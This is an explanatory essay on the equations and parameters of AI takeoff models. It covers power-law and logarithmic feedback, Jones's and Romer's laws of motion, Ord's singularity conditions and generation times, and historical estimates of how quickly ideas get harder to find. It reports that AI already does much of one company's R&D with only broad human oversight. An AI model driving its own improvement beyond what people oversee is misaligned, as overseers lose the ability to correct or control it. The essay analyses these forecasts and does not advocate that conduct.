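# Functional form and parameter fitting in models of AI takeoff

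## What an AI takeoff model is made of

AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do a growing share of the research that improves AI. Takeoff speed is measured by the months or years it takes to get from one level of AI capability to a much higher one. An AI takeoff model is a small system of equations used to forecast this speed. Modellers choose the shape of the equations, called the functional form, and set the numbers in them, called the parameters.

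The models are based on a feedback loop. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into two steps. Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better AI systems. Software improvements can be used in the research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Many recent models therefore hold hardware fixed to test whether software alone could keep the loop accelerating, an outcome their builders call a software intelligence explosion.

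*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that full automation of research need not lead to an explosion, because ideas may get harder to find, or research may run short of something that AI cannot supply. Good was therefore too quick to say "unquestionably". Whether an explosion happens depends on how strong these effects are, which is why people write equations.

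AI already does a measurable share of this work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that AI did 1% of its research and development in March 2026 and 26% in August, largely on its own and with people overseeing it only in broad terms, according to figures cited by Chan and colleagues. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders cannot check much of this because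 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubling in the pace of AI progress is not enough for a takeoff, because the pace could then keep rising, level off or slow down, depending on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next.

### A toy equation

The simplest takeoff model has one line. Let A stand for the level of AI technology. It could be algorithmic efficiency, for example, which goes up when a given result needs less computation. Write Ȧ ("A-dot") for the speed at which A is rising. Then

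Ȧ = kA^p

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from this equation because much recent work reduces to it. The number k sets the initial pace. The exponent p sets how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. Doubling A multiplies Ȧ by 2^p.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, though A keeps growing. If p equals 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. Economists call this case a knife edge because p has to be exactly 1. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A follows a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

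Suppose A is 1 today and k is about 1.1 per year, so that A is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. That is roughly the pace that Cunningham and colleagues use for algorithmic progress. The equation then gives these values:

| p | A after 1 year | after 2 years | after 5 years | Later on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 14 | growth rate sinks towards zero |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 243 | A triples every year |
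| 1.1 | 3.2 | 12 | about 2,900 | infinite after 9.1 years |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | none | none | infinite after 1.8 years |

A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally. Something the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit, would slow the growth before then. A hyperbola can still be the best description of a long period of growth.

Every row of the table has the same functional form, and only the parameter p differs. Fitting a parameter means choosing the value whose curve passes closest to the observations. Fitting this equation can therefore give p = 1.1 rather than 1.5, but the result will always be a power of A.

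Even with the functional form fixed, one observation may not determine p. If new AI tools double every researcher's productivity once and for all, k doubles and p stays the same. The growth rate jumps, and its path after that depends on p. But if p is above 1, the growth rate rises without a jump in k. METR's factor of 1.9 is compatible with either explanation.

Economists call p in the toy equation an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. A 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by about p%, so p is the elasticity of progress with respect to the level of technology. Using a power law means assuming that this elasticity is the same whether A is 1 or a million, though nobody can have measured the elasticity at levels of AI that do not exist yet.

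Ord calls the power law "one very specific way" to write the feedback and considers another, Ȧ = kA log A. This form could arise if A counted AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, because researchers learn a little from one another. Its elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which always exceeds 1, so growth is super-exponential (the growth rate keeps rising), but the elasticity falls towards 1 as A increases.

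If this equation starts at the point where log A is 10, its elasticity is also 1.1. With the same initial pace as before, it multiplies A by 11.7 in two years, against 12.0 for the power law. No existing measurement could detect that gap, because two estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect for yearly progress in algorithms, across the whole process of building a model, are 3.5-fold and 10-fold. After 9.1 years the power law reaches infinity, while the logarithmic equation has multiplied A by about 29 million and never reaches infinity.

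Whether an equation allows an intelligence explosion can depend on how the term is defined. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, so a modeller who picks A log A has ruled one out before looking at any data. Chan and colleagues use the term for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, which either equation allows.

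### From the toy equation to a working model

Technology does not grow out of itself; somebody has to do the research. The equation that gives the speed at which a technology improves is its law of motion, and several recent takeoff models borrow theirs from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here R is research effort and δ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress gets when effort grows, and it falls below 1 when people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. Constant effort yields slowing growth when β is above 0, which economists call the semi-endogenous case, and constant growth when β is 0, the fully endogenous case.

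With a fixed number of human researchers and β above 0, nothing in this equation explodes. The explosion comes in when AI does the research. Ord follows the usual derivation. Let all research labour be AI labour, and let its quantity be computing power C multiplied by efficiency A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Put C × A in place of R, hold C fixed, and the law of motion becomes

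Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the toy equation with p = 1 + λ − β. So p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Ord cautions that A measures efficiency here, so the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour and does not include the intelligence of each AI worker.

The step R = C × A is a production function, a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output, such as land and labour into wheat. The inputs to research effort in Cunningham and colleagues' model are human researchers, AI researchers running on computing power, and a separate stock of computing power for experiments. The form of the function determines whether more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Economists have standard families of these functions, including Cobb-Douglas and CES. If no amount of AI labour can replace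 experiments, a million extra AI researchers add little without computing power to test their ideas.

R = C × A also assumes that research is already fully automated. A model that starts from the present needs an assumption about how AI goes from doing some of the research to doing all of it. The modeler can add a switch that flips on the day of full automation, or split research into tasks that AI takes over gradually.

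Every takeoff model therefore contains three choices of form: the law of motion, the way inputs combine, and the way automation enters. A modeler can make any of these choices without stating it by leaving something out, as R = C × A leaves out experiments. The main reasons for doubting an explosion enter a model through these choices. Among the frictions that Chan and colleagues list, diminishing returns belong to the law of motion, scarce computing power and data to the way inputs combine, and hard-to-automate tasks to the way automation enters. They also list processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Jones's equation can't represent these delays, because in it a better AI speeds up research as soon as it exists.

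Cunningham and colleagues forecast whether an acceleration in AI progress will sustain itself by multiplying three quantities around the feedback loop: the returns to research, the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability, and the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the elasticity of capability at 6.5, from the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (a score that pools many AI benchmarks) against the computing power used in training. They have almost no evidence for the elasticity of research effort, so they solve for its threshold value, 1/6.5, or about 0.15. At that value, each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15%. For comparison,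 they take a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points that Claude models had risen on the index since February 2025. This gives about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value lower still, and they expect the elasticity to be rising. The other two numbers depend on assumptions about functional form. Dividing one growth rate by another gives the returns to research only if progress has been steady, and the 6.5 applies to algorithms as well as computing power only if the two are interchangeable. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. One input has also changed since the paper. Anthropic employees who used the company's most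 capable internal model told METR in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Whether that raises or lowers the 9% depends on how many index points the newer model gained.

### Who builds the models

Computer scientists wrote equations for an intelligence explosion well before economists took up the subject. Ord traces these attempts to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil around 2000, and notes that they considered a wider range of functional forms than recent papers do. For example, Kurzweil preferred A log A to the power law because it avoids reaching infinity in finite time.

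Current takeoff models come mostly from growth economics. Jones built his 1995 law of motion to explain how whole economies grow, with a rising population supplying the extra researchers. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out conditions under which AI automation could make economic growth accelerate or even become explosive. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains that semi-endogenous models usually predict explosive growth once an economy can reinvest its output to make more labour, as it could if AI were a substitute for workers. The review judges that the semi-endogenous account fits economic history fairly well, but acknowledges that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to get.

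In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, turned this theory into a forecasting tool with a report on takeoff speeds under a "compute-centric" framework. The research institute Epoch AI coded the equations as the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets visitors enter their own parameters and summarises 10,000 simulated runs. Each run uses the same equations with newly drawn parameter values, so the spread of results reflects uncertainty about those values but not about the functional form.

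The models of 2025 and 2026 come from a few places. Davidson has moved to Forethought, a research organisation that has published several papers on software intelligence explosions. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland built theirs at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Cunningham and Whitfill work at METR, and their co-authors are economists, mostly at American universities. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and Sören Mindermann of Cambridge led the 2026 overview, which draws on the models for policymakers. Its many authors include people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

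These models come from a small group of researchers. Davidson is an author of the Forethought papers, the GovAI-led overview, and a 2026 paper with three economists that supplies the framework for part of Cunningham and colleagues' work. Several of the models also start from Jones's equation, so any agreement between them is partly due to a shared functional form and is weaker evidence than the same result from models built independently.

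## Choosing how research effort turns into progress

Dividing Jones's law of motion by A gives the growth rate of technology:

Ȧ/A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

Economists have argued mostly about β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and in particular about whether a modeller may set it to exactly 0.

### Two laws from growth economics

Romer (1990) did set it to 0. His A counts designs for new products. Each researcher produces designs at a rate proportional to their own human capital (education and training) and to the stock of designs that already exist. Any number of people can learn from the same design at once, so every researcher can draw on the whole stock. Adding up the researchers gives the fully endogenous law, with λ equal to 1 and R standing for all the human capital in research:

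Ȧ = δ R A

Under this law, an engineer today is more productive than an equally trained engineer a century ago by the same factor that the stock has grown since.

Romer wrote that this proportionality makes unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that theory of this kind cannot settle whether research opportunities are petering out. He kept the proportionality because he knew of no recent evidence that opportunities were petering out, and because it made the algebra easier. He also thought that assumptions about values of A far above the current one mattered little to his question of how other variables affect growth. That last reason does not apply to takeoff models, because people build them to find out what happens when A gets very large.

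Romer's law implies that doubling the research workforce doubles the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that time-series evidence from industrialised economies contradicts this. He modified Romer's model to fit the evidence, in effect letting β be above 0, which gives the semi-endogenous law. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, also argued, without relying on data, that β = 0 requires past discoveries to help current research by a very specific amount. If they help slightly less, growth with a fixed workforce slows down, and if they help slightly more, it speeds up without limit.

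The semi-endogenous law has a price too. Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate n. The growth rate of technology, g, can stay constant only if the push from R^λ, which grows at rate λn, exactly offsets the drag from A^β, which grows at rate βg. So

g = (λ/β) n = r n

In the long run, technology grows r times as fast as research effort, so exponential growth in technology cannot continue if effort stops growing. A research subsidy makes a country richer but does not change its long-run growth rate. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that the model is called "semi-endogenous" because growth depends on an exponential rise in population that the model leaves unexplained.

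A worked example shows how far apart the two laws are. Let λ be 1, let A start at 1 with a growth rate of 100% a year (which, compounded continuously, multiplies A by 2.7 in a year), and let the number of researchers jump tenfold and stay there. After 0.9 years:

| β | A | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 8,100 | 1,000% a year |
| 0.1 | about 610 | 530% a year |
| 0.5 | 30 | 180% a year |
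| 1 | 10 | 100% a year |
| 2 | 4.4 | 53% a year |

In every row, the growth rate first jumps from 100% to 1,000%. With β at 0, the jump is permanent. With β at 1, the growth rate is back to 100% by the time A reaches 10, though A is still well above the 1.9 it would have reached without the extra researchers. Raising β from 0 to only 0.1 cuts the result by a factor of 13, so rounding a small β down to 0 can greatly change the result.

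The value of β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, also affects how much research effort is needed to keep progress fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask how much effort would compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They use published estimates for the whole economy, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so that effort growing at 4% a year produces 1.25% growth in productivity. To make progress ten times faster, effort first has to rise about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It then has to grow at 40% a year instead of 4% to hold that pace while ideas get harder to find. Over the decade, effort rises about 620-fold. If β were 0, the initial 21.5-fold rise would be enough.

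Some growth theorists tried to keep β = 0 without the consequence that a larger population means faster growth. As Jones describes their proposal, a larger population produces more products, so its extra researchers spread out over more product lines and the number working on each line stays the same. Jones replies that this works only if the number of product lines rises in exact proportion to the population. If it rises more slowly, a larger population again means faster growth. If it rises more quickly, the research on each line dwindles and long-run growth depends on population growth, as in his own model.

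Takeoff modellers could borrow the assumption that the number of research lines grows in exact proportion to the number of AI researchers. Effort per line would then never rise, and even fully automated research would give steady growth. But it's hard to see why AI systems that a company has assigned to improve one kind of software would spread out this way.

### When the researchers are AI systems

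The argument between Romer and Jones was about human researchers, whose numbers grow by a few per cent a year. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort is proportional to A, and the law of motion becomes

Ȧ/A = k A^(λ−β)

where the constant k absorbs δ and the computing power. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes less time by the same factor.

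If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A takes 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes about eight and a half months, the third takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes 3.4 years in total. A therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth. If β is 1 instead, every doubling takes a year. If β is 1.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so growth slows.

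So when β is above 0, the outcome depends on whether r exceeds 1. This is a question about parameter values that data could in principle help answer.

When β is 0, the exponent λ − β equals λ, so A reaches infinity in finite time for every positive λ. If the growth rate starts at 100% a year, this takes 1/λ years. Suppose AI researchers duplicated each other's work so much that doubling their number sped up progress by only 7%, which corresponds to a λ of 0.1. A would still reach infinity, after ten years instead of the one year it takes when λ is 1. A modeller who combines Romer's law with AI labour has therefore assumed the explosion. Romer did not assume it, because he held the stock of human capital fixed and expected that it must ultimately approach an upper bound.

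In their review of the economics literature on AI and growth, Trammell and Korinek find the same threshold and distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but technology stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, technology reaches infinity in finite time. Romer's law gives Type I if the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate, and Type II if the researchers are AI systems whose number grows in proportion to A.

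Recent work on takeoff has mostly been about the size of r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, and concludes that software has probably outpaced effort, which would put r above 1. Estimating r from this ratio of growth rates assumes steady progress and the formula g = r n, and therefore the semi-endogenous law. Under Romer's law, the ratio would have no particular meaning, because a growing workforce would have kept raising the growth rate.

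The parameters might also change when AI systems replace people. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to research that attributes about half of the apparent duplication of effort to professions recruiting less able people as they expand. Copies of an AI system don't get less able as their number rises, so λ would be closer to 1, and r higher, than in estimates from human history.

### Laws that are not power laws

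Both standard laws raise R and A to fixed powers. Under a power law in R, the hundredth doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same percentage as the first, but there are reasons to doubt this.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss one alternative in a note, crediting the idea to Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers would first take on the tasks that many can do side by side. Later arrivals would find less and less to do except wait for experiments that have to run one after another. One way to write this is

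Ȧ/A = θ ln R

which drops the idea that discoveries get harder to find and makes the growth rate rise with the logarithm of effort.

They choose the units of R so that the present elasticity of progress with respect to effort is 0.75, the same as in their power law. Even on conservative assumptions, they expect effort to grow roughly ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. With β at 0, that increase would raise productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13-fold. Under the power law, also with β at 0, productivity growth would rise about 180,000-fold.

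A century of progress in a decade requires an average of ten times the usual pace, so MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under the logarithmic law their case "no longer seems clear", especially once ideas get harder to find again. The case is weaker than they suggest, because the 19.6% applies only after the whole increase in effort has happened. If effort rises to its full level at a steady rate over the ten years, the decade yields about 70 years' worth of progress. Their main model, a power law with β = 2.4, gives more than 300.

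They wrote this law for the economy as a whole, but nothing prevents a takeoff modeller from using it for AI software. Setting R proportional to A, and measuring both in the same units, turns it into

Ȧ = θ A ln A

This is the A log A equation that Ord considers as an alternative to the power law. Ord derives it by assuming that AI researchers learn from one another, whereas in the logarithmic law each extra researcher adds less than the last, and the factor A comes from the accumulated technology they all use. The two explanations give the same curve as long as computing power stays fixed. If the number of chips doubled, progress would be a little more than twice as fast under Ord's assumption but would hardly speed up under the logarithmic law.

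Some functional forms produce more explosive growth than any power law. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Agrawal and colleagues in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. A researcher with access to A^φ of the existing ideas can combine them in 2^(A^φ) ways. A parameter α sets how well researchers turn a larger number of combinations into discoveries. At α = 0, discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, which cancels the exponential and gives Jones's law. At any α above 0, growth is singular even with a fixed number of human researchers. Because such growth has not occurred, Trammell and Korinek infer that α is presumably 0 at the moment. In this model, the power law is a special case that holds only while α stays at 0.

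### What makes growth singular

Ord writes Ȧ = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. This lets him ask which feature of the equation produces a singularity.

For growth to be super-exponential, f(A)/A has to rise without limit, since f(A)/A is the growth rate. For growth to be singular, f has to meet a stricter test. Climbing from A to A + dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

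t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. Ord names this the blow-up condition.

The time taken by successive doublings shows how the condition works:

- Under Ȧ = A² each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the total is finite.
- Under Ȧ = A log A the growth rate is log A, which rises by a fixed amount per doubling. The nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows, very slowly, past every limit.
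- Under Ȧ = A (log A)² the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n², and that sum is finite.

The A log A equation therefore gives super-exponential growth without a singularity. Its solution is a double exponential, A₀ raised to the power e^t. If the growth rate starts at 100% a year, A reaches about 6 times its starting value after one year, 600 times after two and 190 million times after three. This equation is in the same class as Trammell and Korinek's Type I explosions.

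There are infinitely many functions like this. Multiplying by log log A gives a triple exponential, multiplying again by log log log A gives a quadruple one, and no number of these factors produces a singularity. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 does. Ȧ = e^A is also singular, although A grows more slowly than any hyperbola as the singularity approaches.

A power law can't produce growth that is super-exponential but not singular, because every p above 1 gives a singularity. Economists who treat p = 1 as a knife edge would consider such growth even less likely than exponential growth. Ord replies that this reasoning depends mostly on the assumed functional form. If the form of f is uncertain as well as p, growth between exponential and singular can have a non-negligible probability. Someone who gives A log A a one-in-ten chance of being right has to give this kind of growth at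 least a one-in-ten chance.

This is correct, but it doesn't show that A log A deserves one in ten. Ord concedes that the zone is still narrow, and that any duplication of effort, or any tendency for ideas to get harder to find, could easily move an equation out of it. If the equation is Ȧ = A^p log A, then p has to be exactly 1 here as well, because p slightly above 1 makes growth singular and p slightly below 1 makes it slow down eventually. The logarithmic law has the same weakness. With any β above 0, and AI labour proportional to A, growth may accelerate for a while but must slow down in the end. Ord says he would regard the A log A case as little more than an interesting footnote if feedback didn't take time.

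### The time for one round of the loop

Like Jones's law, all the equations so far assume that an improvement in AI feeds back into research immediately. Real improvements come in rounds, and Ord thinks many of the feedback loops take months or years. Forethought acknowledges that some quantities in its model grow continuously when they should grow in small steps.

Ord first replaces the differential equation with one that moves in steps. If Aₙ is the level after n rounds, then

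Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

No choice of f makes this singular when every round takes the same time. Only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The equation Ȧ = A², starting from A = 1 and a growth rate of 100% a year, shows how much the rounds matter:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous feedback | infinite | none | none |
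| Rounds of three months | 3.7 | about 3,200 | about 10^47 |
| Rounds of one year | 2 | 6 | 42 |

With yearly rounds, A is only 42 after three years but passes 3 million after five. The figure of 10^47 is absurd as a forecast, but it shows that growth can be extremely fast even when A is finite on every date.

Rounds need not all take the same time, so Ord lets the nth round take a time Tₙ, which he calls the generation time. His Singularity Theorem states that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

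- The sum of all the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- Aₙ grows past every limit as the rounds go on.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. If the second fails, A stays below some bound even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, A passes every finite level before the date given by the sum of the generation times.

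Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose every round multiplies A by 2^A, and the nth round takes 1/n of a year. Growth is extremely fast but not singular, because the sum of 1/n is infinite. Now suppose the nth round adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 of a year. This growth is singular even though the improvements keep getting smaller, because the sum of 1/n^1.01 is finite. Singular growth therefore requires rounds that shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite, but the size of each improvement hardly matters as long as the improvements add up to infinity.

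Ord illustrates this with an example of Solomonoff's in which AI systems do all the work of keeping chip speeds doubling. Each doubling also doubles the speed of the AI researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Speed still becomes infinite in finite time when progress is modelled in rounds instead of with continuous equations, because the rounds get shorter.

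For growth to be singular, meaning that A becomes infinite in finite time, the generation time must shrink, not just the doubling time. If each round lasts a year and A rises by ever larger factors, the doubling time falls towards zero, but A is still finite after any number of years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The loops he lists take anywhere from decades, for a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology, to months, for better ways of training a model from scratch, to seconds, for an AI agent that rewrites the software around itself. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI research better, and he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. He bases this on judgement rather than measurement, and recommends requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

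Forethought is more optimistic about shortening the rounds. It expects training time to slow progress, but argues that more efficient algorithms could make training runs and experiments progressively faster. It estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has halved about every six months. These gains shorten training only if developers use them for speed, and Forethought notes that companies use them partly to build more capable models at the same or greater cost. Still, its disagreement with Ord is smaller than it looks, because Forethought claims that AI could become dramatically more capable within months, which does not require generation times to reach zero.

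The delay matters long before A reaches infinity. In the example with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the first doubling takes a year. After four doublings, A has risen only 16-fold, but the doubling time is down to three months, the length of the shortest training run that Chan and colleagues mention. From then on, A doubles in the continuous equation faster than anyone could train a new system, so improvements that depend on new training runs could not feed back in time to produce that growth.

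### Floors and ceilings

Suppose generation times fall to some minimum and stay there. Growth then becomes exponential, at a pace limited by that minimum, if every round multiplies A by the same factor, and linear if every round adds the same amount to A.

Ord finds the first of these plausible and sketches how an intelligence explosion might then go. Growth is exponential while humans do the research. As AI takes over the work, the rounds shorten and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds can't shorten any further, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally A nears a ceiling and levels off. In this account, a hyperbola could fit the super-exponential phase well, but extending it into the next phase would be misleading.

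Economists' power laws leave out the last phase, in which progress levels off. A β above 0 makes each further improvement harder, but no value of β stops growth. Ord regards this as a by-product of the power law. It is easy to fix by subtracting a term that starts small and grows large, which produces a plateau. The textbook case is Ȧ = kA − kA²/K, where A grows almost exponentially at first and levels off at K.

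It is hard to know where K is. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from those of current chips, neural networks and the available training data. He warns that an explosion could stall at any of these limits, or earlier, because of some weakness in the AI that started it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest there is a lot of room for improvement. They estimate very roughly that language models use about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human does by adulthood, and they expect the limit to lie well beyond human efficiency.

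If the ceiling is that far away, it hardly affects the timing of a hyperbolic forecast. With p at 1.5 and a starting growth rate of 100% a year, A reaches infinity after two years, and it passes 100,000 about two days before that.

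## What economic history says about ideas getting harder to find

If β is 0 and AI does all the research, the model produces an explosion whatever the other parameters are. Whether β is above 0 is partly a historical question, which economists have debated since the 1990s, mostly using data on whole countries.

### More researchers without faster growth

Jones's 1995 paper compared the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States with growth in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for, and economists use it as a stand-in for technology. Between 1950 and the late 1980s, the number of researchers rose about fivefold, while TFP growth stayed flat or fell. If λ were 1 and β were 0, as in Romer's law, TFP growth should also have risen about fivefold.

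This is strong evidence against β = 0 only if λ is reasonably large. If β = 0 and λ = 0.05, five times as many researchers would raise TFP growth by 8%, from 1.5% a year to 1.6%, and nobody could detect that change in the data.

The best-known later evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, whose 2017 working paper goes back to the 1930s. They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of effective researchers. They estimate that number by dividing US investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. This investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, books and films. By this measure, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity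 has fallen 41-fold. TFP growth fell by less than half, so most of the 41-fold drop comes from the rise in effort.

If λ is 1, research productivity should stay constant when β is 0 and fall β times as fast as technology grows when β is above 0. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by about 1.5%, so β is a little over 3. The estimate is 3.4 in the working paper and 3.1 in the published version. On the working paper's numbers, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

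If β is 3.1 and λ is 1, r is about 0.32, roughly a third of what a software intelligence explosion requires. If AI software followed the same law as the whole economy, automating research would produce a burst of progress that faded.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a blog comment on the working paper by Bloom and colleagues, questions whether constant percentage growth is the right benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For the economy as a whole, the choice between percentage and absolute growth makes little difference. Jones (2022) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that with β near 3, even improvements of a fixed absolute size take more and more research. Percentages are the right unit for takeoff models because a 10% gain in efficiency lets the same chips run 10% more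 AI researchers.

However, TFP is a rough measure of ideas, because it also rises when workers and capital move to firms that use them better. Jones counts declining misallocation among the main sources of US growth since 1950. If a third of TFP growth came from such moves, technology would have grown by only 1% a year, and the same fall in research productivity would put β near 4.7 and r near 0.2.

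### The product-variety reply

The theorists who kept β at 0 by spreading researchers over more product lines, among them Peretto, Young and Howitt, published their models in 1998 and 1999 as an answer to Jones. Economists call these models Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter. If N is the number of product lines, the law becomes

Ȧ/A = δ (R/N)^λ

When N is proportional to the workforce, growth depends on research intensity, the share of workers who do research. A subsidy that permanently raises this share permanently raises growth.

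A more general law includes both theories:

Ȧ/A = δ (R/N^ω)^λ A^(−β)

The exponent ω (omega) determines how strongly extra product lines dilute research. Jones proposed a hybrid model in 1999 in which the dilution is only partial.

| Theory | β | ω | What steady growth requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumpeterian | 0 | 1 | constant research intensity |
| Semi-endogenous | above 0 | 0 | research effort growing in step with technology |
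| Hybrid | above 0 | between 0 and 1 | research effort outgrowing its dilution |

Economists can test the reply within a single product line, where dilution should play no part. If the Schumpeterian theorists are right, a constant number of researchers working on corn should keep corn yields growing at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues ran this test for computer chips, four crops, medical research and several hundred listed companies. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.

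They report β for each case with λ set to 1, so r is its inverse:

| Case | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Cotton yields | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 at the highest β |
| Listed companies | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

The ranges come from different measures of the same case. For cotton, one of the two measures gives a negative β, meaning that research became more productive. Research on two kinds of cancer also became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and less productive after that. The company figures are the weakest because they measure ideas by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, and young companies usually grow more slowly as they age, whether or not they run out of ideas. Still, fewer than 5%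 of the companies had roughly constant research productivity.

This counts against the reply, though Bloom and colleagues describe a way it could still be right. All the extra researchers might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number kept inventing new ones at a constant rate. They think this unlikely, because no growth model explains why the number of people inventing new products would stay fixed as the economy grows.

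### Tests on national data

Other economists tested the reply on national statistics, and most of them favoured the Schumpeterian theory. Their tests check whether time series are stationary or cointegrated. A series is stationary if it keeps returning to a fixed level. Two upward-trending series are cointegrated if some weighted difference between them is stationary, so that they never drift apart permanently. TFP growth in rich countries is roughly stationary. The Schumpeterian theory therefore requires research intensity to be stationary too, whereas the semi-endogenous theory requires TFP and research effort to be cointegrated.

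Ha and Howitt (2007) found that research intensity in the United States was stationary, and they found no cointegration between TFP and research effort. Both results fit the Schumpeterian theory. Madsen (2008), in *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, reached the same conclusion using a century of data from the OECD countries, in which research effort moved with the number of products and was only weakly linked to TFP.

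But Madsen's estimates of λ are mostly below 0.04. At that value, doubling research intensity raises the growth rate by less than 3%, for example from 1.5% a year to 1.54%, so a government could hardly speed up growth by raising research intensity. In a takeoff model, a λ this small would still produce a singularity, because β is 0, but it would take at least 25 years to arrive if software starts out growing at 100% a year.

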